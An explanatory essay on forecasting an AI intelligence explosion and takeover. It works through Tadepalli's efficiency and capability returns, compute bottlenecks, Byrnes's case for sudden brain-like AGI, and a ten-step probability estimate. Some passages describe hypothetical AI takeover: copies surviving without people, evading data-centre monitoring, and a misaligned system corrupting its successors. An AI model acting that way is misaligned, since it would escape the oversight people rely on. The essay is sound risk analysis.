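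## A 49% estimate that automated AI research sustains itself

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI getting better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, and the group set many of the relevant inputs by judgment. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) used data on recent AI progress to test a similar condition. A software intelligence explosion occurs if better software alone would keep AI progress speeding up after the numbers of chips and human researchers stopped growing. This happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases. Breaking that estimate into its parts shows a good deal about which facts would settle the question.

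### Capability and efficiency

Economists usually model innovation by adding up all research effort into a single total, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On that view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can already do.

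The terms "capability" and "efficiency" are used slightly differently here than in everyday speech. Capability rises only when an AI becomes able to do a task it couldn't do before, so if an AI that already writes code starts writing better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency. "Computing power" means the chips that run finished AI systems as automated researchers, not the chips that train new systems.

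The equation for progress is

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

and two more equations link the level of technology to efficiency (ν) and capability (α):

ν = c × A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, Ȧ | The level of AI technology, and the speed at which it rises |
| R | Research output of people and AI together |
| δ, c | Constants that set the scale |
| λ | How much more progress comes from more research (at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work) |
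| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |
| η | Percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by 1% |
| μ | Percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when A rises by 1% |
| σ | How well plenty of work on one research task makes up for too little on another (between 0 and 1; 0 means not at all) |

The share of tasks that only people can do, 1 − α, keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

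### Why both returns must exceed 1

Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of AI technology:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The last factor slows growth as ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up only if R^λ rises faster than A^β. With people and chips fixed, research output can rise only if AI improves, and two limits cap how far it can rise.

One is the total supply of labour. If there are L human researchers and Z chips, the chips do the work of νZ = cZA^η researchers, so R cannot exceed L + cZA^η. Once AI labour dwarfs human labour, this ceiling rises in line with A^η, and the growth rate can rise no faster than A^(λη − β). If λη is smaller than β, growth dies away. An explosion therefore needs

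r_E = λη / β > 1.

The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, the L researchers still have to cover the remaining share 1 − α, which limits output to

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) = L × A^(μ/(1 − σ)).

If σ were 0, research would move at the pace of its slowest task. Halving the human share would double the ceiling, because each remaining task would get twice as many people. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, plenty of work elsewhere makes up for part of the shortage, and halving the human share raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Putting this ceiling into the growth equation gives the other condition:

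r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

In the long run, research output follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly, so an explosion occurs if and only if both returns exceed 1. A very high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI might be stuck at half of all research tasks. Even infinite computing power would then raise output to no more than about six times what the same people would produce alone. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't speed up come to make up most of the total cost. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, AI might be able to do 99% of tasks while the chips can run only two automated researchers for every human one. Output would then be at most three times the human level, because the same small workforce is spread over more tasks. Without efficiency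 gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

### Measuring the returns

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β alone. Tadepalli gets round this by looking at a period in which research effort and technology both grew steadily. A constant growth rate requires λg_R = βg_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort and g_A that of technology. Substituting for λ/β turns the two returns into ratios of growth rates:

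r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_α is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks.

Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.86 for staff and 0.92 for efficiency, and the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07.

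The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with openly available models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split evenly among three estimates (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09) of how much less computing power it takes to train a system to a fixed standard. The lowest excludes gains that appear only in very large training runs, and those are most of the gains. The efficiency return would be 1.36 with the price estimate alone and about 0.1 with the lowest estimate alone, so the weights matter as much as the data in putting the result just above 1.

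Capability is harder, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The remaining ingredient is how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work still left to people. About 46% of the growth in horizons came from better software and the rest from more training compute, which an explosion with fixed hardware can't count on. Together these give

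r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45,

where 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would stay above 1 even if horizons took as long as 15 months to double. This margin matters because horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks appear to have grown much more slowly than those on benchmarks. The weakest input is k, which was fitted to just 15 tasks longer than four hours. None of them was longer than 18.5 hours, while AI research projects can take months. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4.

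### The simulation

Tadepalli gave each of the six inputs a range and drew 200,000 sets of values.

| | Point estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | – | – | 49% |

In 37% of draws, only capability improves fast enough, in 7% only efficiency does, and in 7% neither does. The median capability return across the draws is 2.01, well below the point estimate, because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.

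Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws in which automated AI research sustains itself, not the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so wider or narrower ranges would change the figure even if nothing in the world changed. The figure also depends on the assumption that the model is right.

### What the two returns have in common

Multiplying the separate figures (56% × 85% ≈ 48%) would treat the two returns as independent, but both contain λ/β. If ideas get harder to find faster than expected, β is larger and both returns fall. If researchers duplicate less of one another's work, λ is larger and both rise. In the measured version, both returns are divided by g_R.

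If λ/β were the only uncertain quantity, the capability return would always be 3.2 times the efficiency return, so capability would pass the threshold whenever efficiency did. The probability that both pass would then equal the probability that efficiency passes, and multiplying it by a second probability would make the estimate too low.

In this simulation, the mistake changes the estimate by only about one percentage point, because growth in research effort ranges only from 0.64 to 1.15 and most of the uncertainty comes from inputs that affect only one of the two returns.

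The 49% has its own independence assumption, though. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. This is a weak reason, since unrelated sources can measure related things. Faster progress in algorithms would probably raise both efficiency growth and the share of horizon growth that comes from software. One of Tadepalli's cross-checks on that share also uses one of the four efficiency estimates. The separate chances that the two returns exceed 1 are 56% and 85%, so the chance that both do could be from 41% to 56%, and links of this kind would move it towards the top of that range.

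### The rate that decides most of it

Tadepalli uses a standard sensitivity measure to show how much it would help to know one input exactly. Each draw ends in either an explosion or none, and the variance of that outcome across draws is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of that variance on average. Learning the growth of research effort would remove 11%, and no other single input would remove more than 2%. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would together remove 24%. The remaining 31% arises because the effect of efficiency progress depends on the values of the other inputs.

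Sorting the draws by efficiency progress shows the same thing more clearly. Explosions occur in 0% of draws in the slowest fifth, to the nearest per cent, and in 85% in the fastest fifth. Both figures follow almost directly from the ranges. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows at less than about 0.66 a year, while research effort never grows at less than 0.64, so the efficiency return almost never exceeds 1. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows at more than about 1.29, which is above the highest value for research effort, so the efficiency return always exceeds 1. An explosion then depends only on the capability condition, which holds in 85% of all draws.

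The 49% estimate depends mostly on one badly measured rate. If companies published how much computing power they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance, the estimate could rise or fall substantially.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which often means training models. Tadepalli's model includes no experiments, and its chips only run automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined the resulting objection that if a vast automated workforce has to share a fixed stock of chips for its experiments, most of its extra ideas may go untested.

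They suppose that AI can already replace human researchers completely, and write progress as

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is the computing power available for research, L is human and AI labour combined, θ is a constant, and F turns K and L into effective research effort. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in Tadepalli's notation. The answer depends on σ, which here measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Tadepalli's σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, so the two values are not comparable.

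| σ between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion | The same condition in terms of β |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in F. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, and an explosion is possible. When σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort no matter how many automated researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then produce an explosion without AI.

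Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) split their spending between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power and labour are good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58. But useful experiments may have to grow as AI systems do. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest systems, they got σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

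The data don't show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They report that their checks left the results qualitatively similar. But one check, which priced computing power differently, lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

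Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to grow with the largest systems, because an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also lets companies train systems that are effectively twice as large. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale. Researchers already make some such predictions from very small models, and nobody knows how much automated researchers could improve on them.

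If we treat the 49% as a probability and assume an independent, even chance that experiments block an explosion completely, the estimate falls to about 25%. Tadepalli calls experimental computing power one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so the correction is significant.

Including other factors that Tadepalli's model omits would raise the estimate. The model treats an AI with better research judgment than any human only as a more efficient worker, although superhuman research taste drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. It also never reaches full automation of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback loops in which progress in one research sector speeds up others and higher output pays for more research. Tadepalli's model leaves these loops out because it holds hardware fixed.

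### A calibration of the present

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research effort) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

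They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Since 9% is an average over more than a year, the latest points could be worth more. If the twelvefold speed-up that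 Anthropic's staff reported to METR in October were accurate and had taken the same 16 points, the gain would be 17% per point and the loop would have crossed the threshold. But the newer system presumably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the gain per point.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI's present contribution is large enough, while Tadepalli tests whether it would eventually become large enough if recent trends continued. Both put the return to research effort close to 1, but their agreement is weak evidence because they rely on some of the same estimates of algorithmic progress and staff growth.

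### How fast an explosion would be

Any return above 1 counts as an explosion in the simulation, even if the acceleration is gentle. At Tadepalli's point estimate of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%, so speeding up AI progress tenfold would take nearly 50 doublings. If that long-run formula applied from the start and growth started at recent rates, the tenfold speed-up would take at least 15 years. An explosion that slow could hardly cause a fast takeover by itself, and some of the draws in the 49% are even slower.

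Higher returns would make progress accelerate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider fully automated AI research, with no human tasks left to slow it. They cite estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the uncertainty intervals for two of the three areas include returns below 1, and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data.

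It also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of feedback takes some minimum time, progress cannot become infinite by any fixed date, as it does in the simpler equations, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Large training runs can take three months or more, so this delay could matter in a takeoff lasting only a year or two.

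Chance also affects when an explosion happens. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, used the same λ and β but let improvements arrive at random. When each improvement doubled software quality, the explosion came between about 10 and 32 months after the start in 90% of cases. They present these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as a forecast.

### An explosion is not yet a takeover

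None of these conditions concerns AI systems' goals, who supervises them or what they can control outside a research lab. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a possible consequence of an explosion. If people do less of the research, they may lose the chance and the skill to notice problems, and a system with the wrong goals could corrupt its successors. But Chan and colleagues also describe ways people might stay in control during an explosion. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond, and it could also speed up safety research. Neither Tadepalli's simulation nor the data behind it provides evidence about how likely a fast takeover is once an explosion is under way.

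The 49% is also not an upper limit on the chance of a fast takeover, because it applies to a world in which hardware and staff stop growing. Both are growing quickly, and AI could become dangerous with their help even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. The estimate also has no date. An explosion could begin in 2029 or 2045 under the same conditions, so assigning the 49% to AGI soon or AGI hard requires a separate forecast of when AI will be able to do most of the research.

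## AGI hard: Steven Byrnes's case for a late and sudden takeoff

The AI Futures Project and Tadepalli both extrapolate from today's language models. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at Astera, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different approach will. He thinks most of the work lies in getting that approach to do anything impressive. Once it does, superintelligence would follow within about two years, on cheap hardware, in a world that had hardly prepared for it.

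### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AI with the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain. It would start with no knowledge, work things out for itself, and keep learning for as long as it ran. Nobody knows how the key part of the algorithm works. Byrnes thinks it is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units and, in his view, learns almost everything from scratch.

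Byrnes thinks the algorithm is fairly simple because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain, and because evolution changed the brain little after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, unmodified. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". He thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

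Byrnes's example of something current AI can't do is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. One reader objected that almost no human can do that either. Byrnes replied that he meant it to illustrate how much more capable than current AI a system could be, not to define AGI.

Byrnes argues that a much better algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, because people sometimes miss good ideas for decades, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A hard problem can still have an elegant solution. The brain shows that a very different learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that a small group could build one quickly.

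### Why the last stretch would be short

Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this also limits them, since it is unclear how imitation could take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would not get this head start. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

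A brain-like system would therefore look like a curiosity until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that might stop it short of superintelligence would already have stopped it before that point. He offers his estimates as rough guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wait until the new approach arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |
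| Research needed to get from clearly relevant to superintelligent | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware for human-level AI, including training | About one gaming graphics card |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks, on perhaps ten data-centre chips |

Byrnes reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. His hardware guess implies about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

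Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, so monitoring the largest data centres would do little to prevent it. The chips that companies had installed for language models could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might let the AI take over and survive without people. Self-improvement plays only a small part, because Byrnes thinks the dangerous jump will already have happened by the time AI is good enough at research to improve itself. This route would therefore be no less likely if Tadepalli's conditions for a software intelligence explosion were not met.

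The range of 5 to 25 years runs from 2030 to 2050, so nearly all of it falls under AGI hard. Byrnes doesn't divide probability within the range or rule out earlier or later dates. He also doesn't give his own probability of a takeover, although he calls estimates of catastrophe below about 50% wildly over-optimistic.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that he expects people to build a crude version of any new approach before a good one, and to run it on a very large cluster of chips. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use that cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

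Byrnes had challenged gradualists to name a bottleneck that would slow the last stretch. Greenblatt suggested efficiency, because the first versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt added that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to develop.

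Byrnes agrees that the approach will work badly before it works well, but he claims the bad versions will do only what language models can already do, so nobody outside the field will notice much. Another commenter objected that evolution improves brains through small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the parts of the algorithm should be useful separately. A third replied that engineers copying a steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until they added the last piece, even though the original developed gradually.

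Greenblatt also expects developers to blend the new approach with language models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes doubts there is much to blend, because AI researchers already know about the brain's other learning mechanisms and the cortex's algorithm is the part they lack. He thinks adding imitation would do harm. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a module that made her repeat it in similar situations would probably get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from imitation in a broad sense, and that a system with far more human data could get more out of it.

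AlphaZero is an awkward example for Byrnes because, as Greenblatt pointed out, computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Greenblatt estimated that a program like AlphaZero gains two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computation, so going from a skilled player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, Greenblatt expected a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate, covering the distance of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

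Greenblatt's disagreement with Byrnes does not depend on whether language models lead to AGI. Greenblatt gave only a 65% chance that they would be the main route, even if AGI came before 2035. Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff on the grounds that computing power drives progress and that crude versions of a technology usually precede good ones, and both reasons could apply to a brain-like system. Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one in under two weeks. Greenblatt thought a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress was more likely, with a 10% chance before AI fully automates AI research and a 20% chance at any time before extreme superintelligence.

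Greenblatt forecast a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of around a decade. A takeover within a few years of a sharp rise in capability counts as fast, so much of his range is fast, as Byrnes's forecast is. The two forecasters disagree more about how much warning people would get.

Greenblatt seems to be right about the early versions. Large data centres already exist, so a brain-like algorithm could run at scale even if it were a thousand times too inefficient, and Byrnes's argument requires it to be unimpressive even then. But those data centres could also make the jump larger once the algorithm improved, which is close to Kokotajlo's reason for thinking that a late takeoff might be extremely fast.

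### How quickly researchers use up the easy gains

Byrnes had asked Greenblatt what progress in language-model algorithms consisted of, and Greenblatt replied that companies kept much of it secret. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other, untested innovations contributed less than another tenfold gain. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the total gain came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger.

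Byrnes used these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The largest gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Beyond that and well-chosen training settings, he estimated that better learning algorithms had improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he took a recent program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggested that this roughly 600-fold saving might break down as

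6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If researchers get close to the limit of a method soon after they discover it, a brain-like approach wouldn't need years of small improvements. Byrnes calls the evidence weak and notes that he has never trained a language model. The history also supports Greenblatt in one respect, because gains that appear mainly in large training runs make computing power more important. Byrnes's tenfold figure leaves out advances that are hard to express as efficiency, such as long-form reasoning. Those advances took years and made the models far more useful.

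Byrnes's account also matters for the AGI soon pathway. The cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year, which he attributes mainly to training small models on the output of ever better large ones. Tadepalli gives an estimate of this kind half the weight in the figure for efficiency. If hardware stopped growing, the large models might improve more slowly, and so might the small models trained on their output. A forecaster who accepts Byrnes's explanation should therefore assign a lower probability to a software explosion based on language models.

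### The premise after 2026

*Foom & Doom 1* asserts that language models will stall but doesn't argue for it. Byrnes argued for the claim in March 2026, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it. He imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not build on their ideas, however long it reasoned.

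A human student's brain changes as she reads, but a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay fixed after training. The model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token takes one pass through a limited number of layers. To understand eigenvectors from a textbook, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks one pass has too few steps for that. The next pass starts with the same weights, so the model still can't understand the textbook or any notes it has written.

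A commenter replied that written notes carry the results of one pass into the next, and that training could teach a model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes countered that such notes only add to the textbook. The commenter also argued that automating AI research might not need much of this kind of learning, since the field's main concepts already exist. This objection is more damaging for a forecast because, if it is right, language models could speed up AI development, or find their own replacement, without passing Byrnes's test.

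Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but some researchers expected a solution to continual learning anyway. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying one in 2026. If developers can add continual learning to language models cheaply, the two approaches are no longer sharply distinct.

Language models' achievements in 2026 were a hard test of Byrnes's case. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The proof was about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and the checks confirmed it. In IBTimes UK's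 *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and admits that he has a limited grasp of some of the mathematics.

Other results needed less human guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, had instead raised the share of relevant zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Simon Willison (2026) noted, however, that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Willison also describes a 60-hour cryptography project by Claude Mythos Preview in which people mainly told the model not to give up.

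These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. They also count against Byrnes's claim that the models break down when a task has many interconnected layers unlike anything in their training data, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 175,187 files. But his central claim is about new concepts. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Claude's key ideas were ways of combining existing methods. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that nobody yet understood how the proof worked. Until somebody does, it's unclear whether it contains a new concept on the scale of the matrix. Mathematics also gives a model reliable feedback on every attempt, unlike running a company.

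The evidence from long tasks is similar. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that a newer model, Fable, finished a similar game in about 50 hours in June. So models can pursue a goal for a long time without changes to their weights, at least in old games that people have documented thoroughly. But Greenblatt finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in ordinary company work than on benchmarks, which fits Byrnes's view better. On balance, the premise is less likely than it was in 2025, but it could still be true.

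### A new approach could come soon

Needing a new approach doesn't put AGI after 2031 by itself. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, applied Lindy's Law in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a rule of thumb on which a wait that has lasted a years will probably last about a years more. The chance that it ends within t years is

t / (a + t).

The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less. Over the five years to the end of 2031, the formula gives a probability of 5/14, or 36%, for the smaller advance and 5/21, or 24%, for the larger. These figures are crude because each rests on a single past interval, and the advance might not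 lead to AGI.

AI might shorten the search for a new architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes Altman betting that another architecture remains to be found, as big a gain as the transformer was, and suggesting that people use AI to look for it. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. But METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which suggests the models may be more than ordinary tools.

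Alexander also disputes that the takeoff would be sudden. He expects companies to turn to new approaches only when scaling stops working, and then to continue progressing from the same level at the same rate. His argument would not apply to an obscure group whose method needs hardly any hardware. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes heavy investment in alternatives to language models, which makes a promising one less likely to stay obscure.

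### Later, but more dangerous when it comes

Doubts about language models lower the chance of an early takeover, but they can raise the chance that AGI leads to a fast one when it arrives. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that language models are enough for AGI and a 40% chance that it needs a brain-like approach.

| | Language models are enough | A brain-like approach is needed |
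|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2031 | 70% | 10% |
| AGI between 2032 and 2050 | 20% | 60% |
| Fast takeover by the end of 2050, if AGI arrives | 20% | 50% |

Leaving non-AGI takeovers aside, the two pathways come to

AGI soon: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10.4%

AGI hard: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 14.4%.

In this example, a fast takeover follows in 23% of cases if AGI arrives by 2031 and in 40% if it arrives later. Late AGI is more dangerous only because it is more likely to be brain-like.

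If the forecaster finds Byrnes more convincing and changes the weights to 30% for language models and 70% for a brain-like approach, AGI soon falls to 7.7%, AGI hard rises to 22.2%, and the total rises from 24.8% to 29.9%. That increase depends on the table's 50% chance that a brain-like AGI leads to a fast takeover. If that chance were below about 26%, the same change in weights would lower the total, because it also makes AGI less likely to arrive by 2050.

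With the original weights, reaching the end of 2031 without AGI would slightly raise the chance of a fast takeover by 2050. Having no AGI by then has a probability of 30% if language models are enough and 90% if they are not, so the chance that AGI needs a brain-like approach would rise from 40% to 67%. The chance of a fast takeover by 2050 would then be 14.4/54, or about 27%.

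## AGI hard as a product of ten steps

Byrnes expects AGI to come late because researchers still have to find one crucial algorithm. AGI could also come late because it needs many things at once, even if most of them are fairly likely on their own. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders of OpenAI listed ten such requirements, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They entered the paper in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on how likely AGI was by 2043.

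### A demanding definition

The contest defined AGI as something like "AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set human cost at $25 an hour. Many systems that people would call AGI fail this definition, such as a superhuman system that costs thousands of dollars an hour, or a cheap one that does most jobs brilliantly but others badly. Many valuable tasks are physical, so the definition also requires good robots.

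The partition's definition of AGI is easier to meet than that of transformative AGI, because it covers only cognitive work and has no cost requirement. AGI in that sense could arrive years before transformative AGI, so a forecaster can't enter 0.4% as the chance of AGI by 2043.

### The steps and their product

| Step to be achieved by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
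|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
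| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Faster learning is a separate step because some skills come only from practice in the real world. A generally intelligent AI might still be unable to do most jobs by 2043 if it needed as many years as a person to learn each one. War matters largely because China might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

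The ten steps have an average probability of about 58% (the geometric mean), but multiplied together they come to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities for the steps, and that even 3% was unlikely. They still expected stunning progress in AI before 2043, and a much better chance of transformative AGI after that year.

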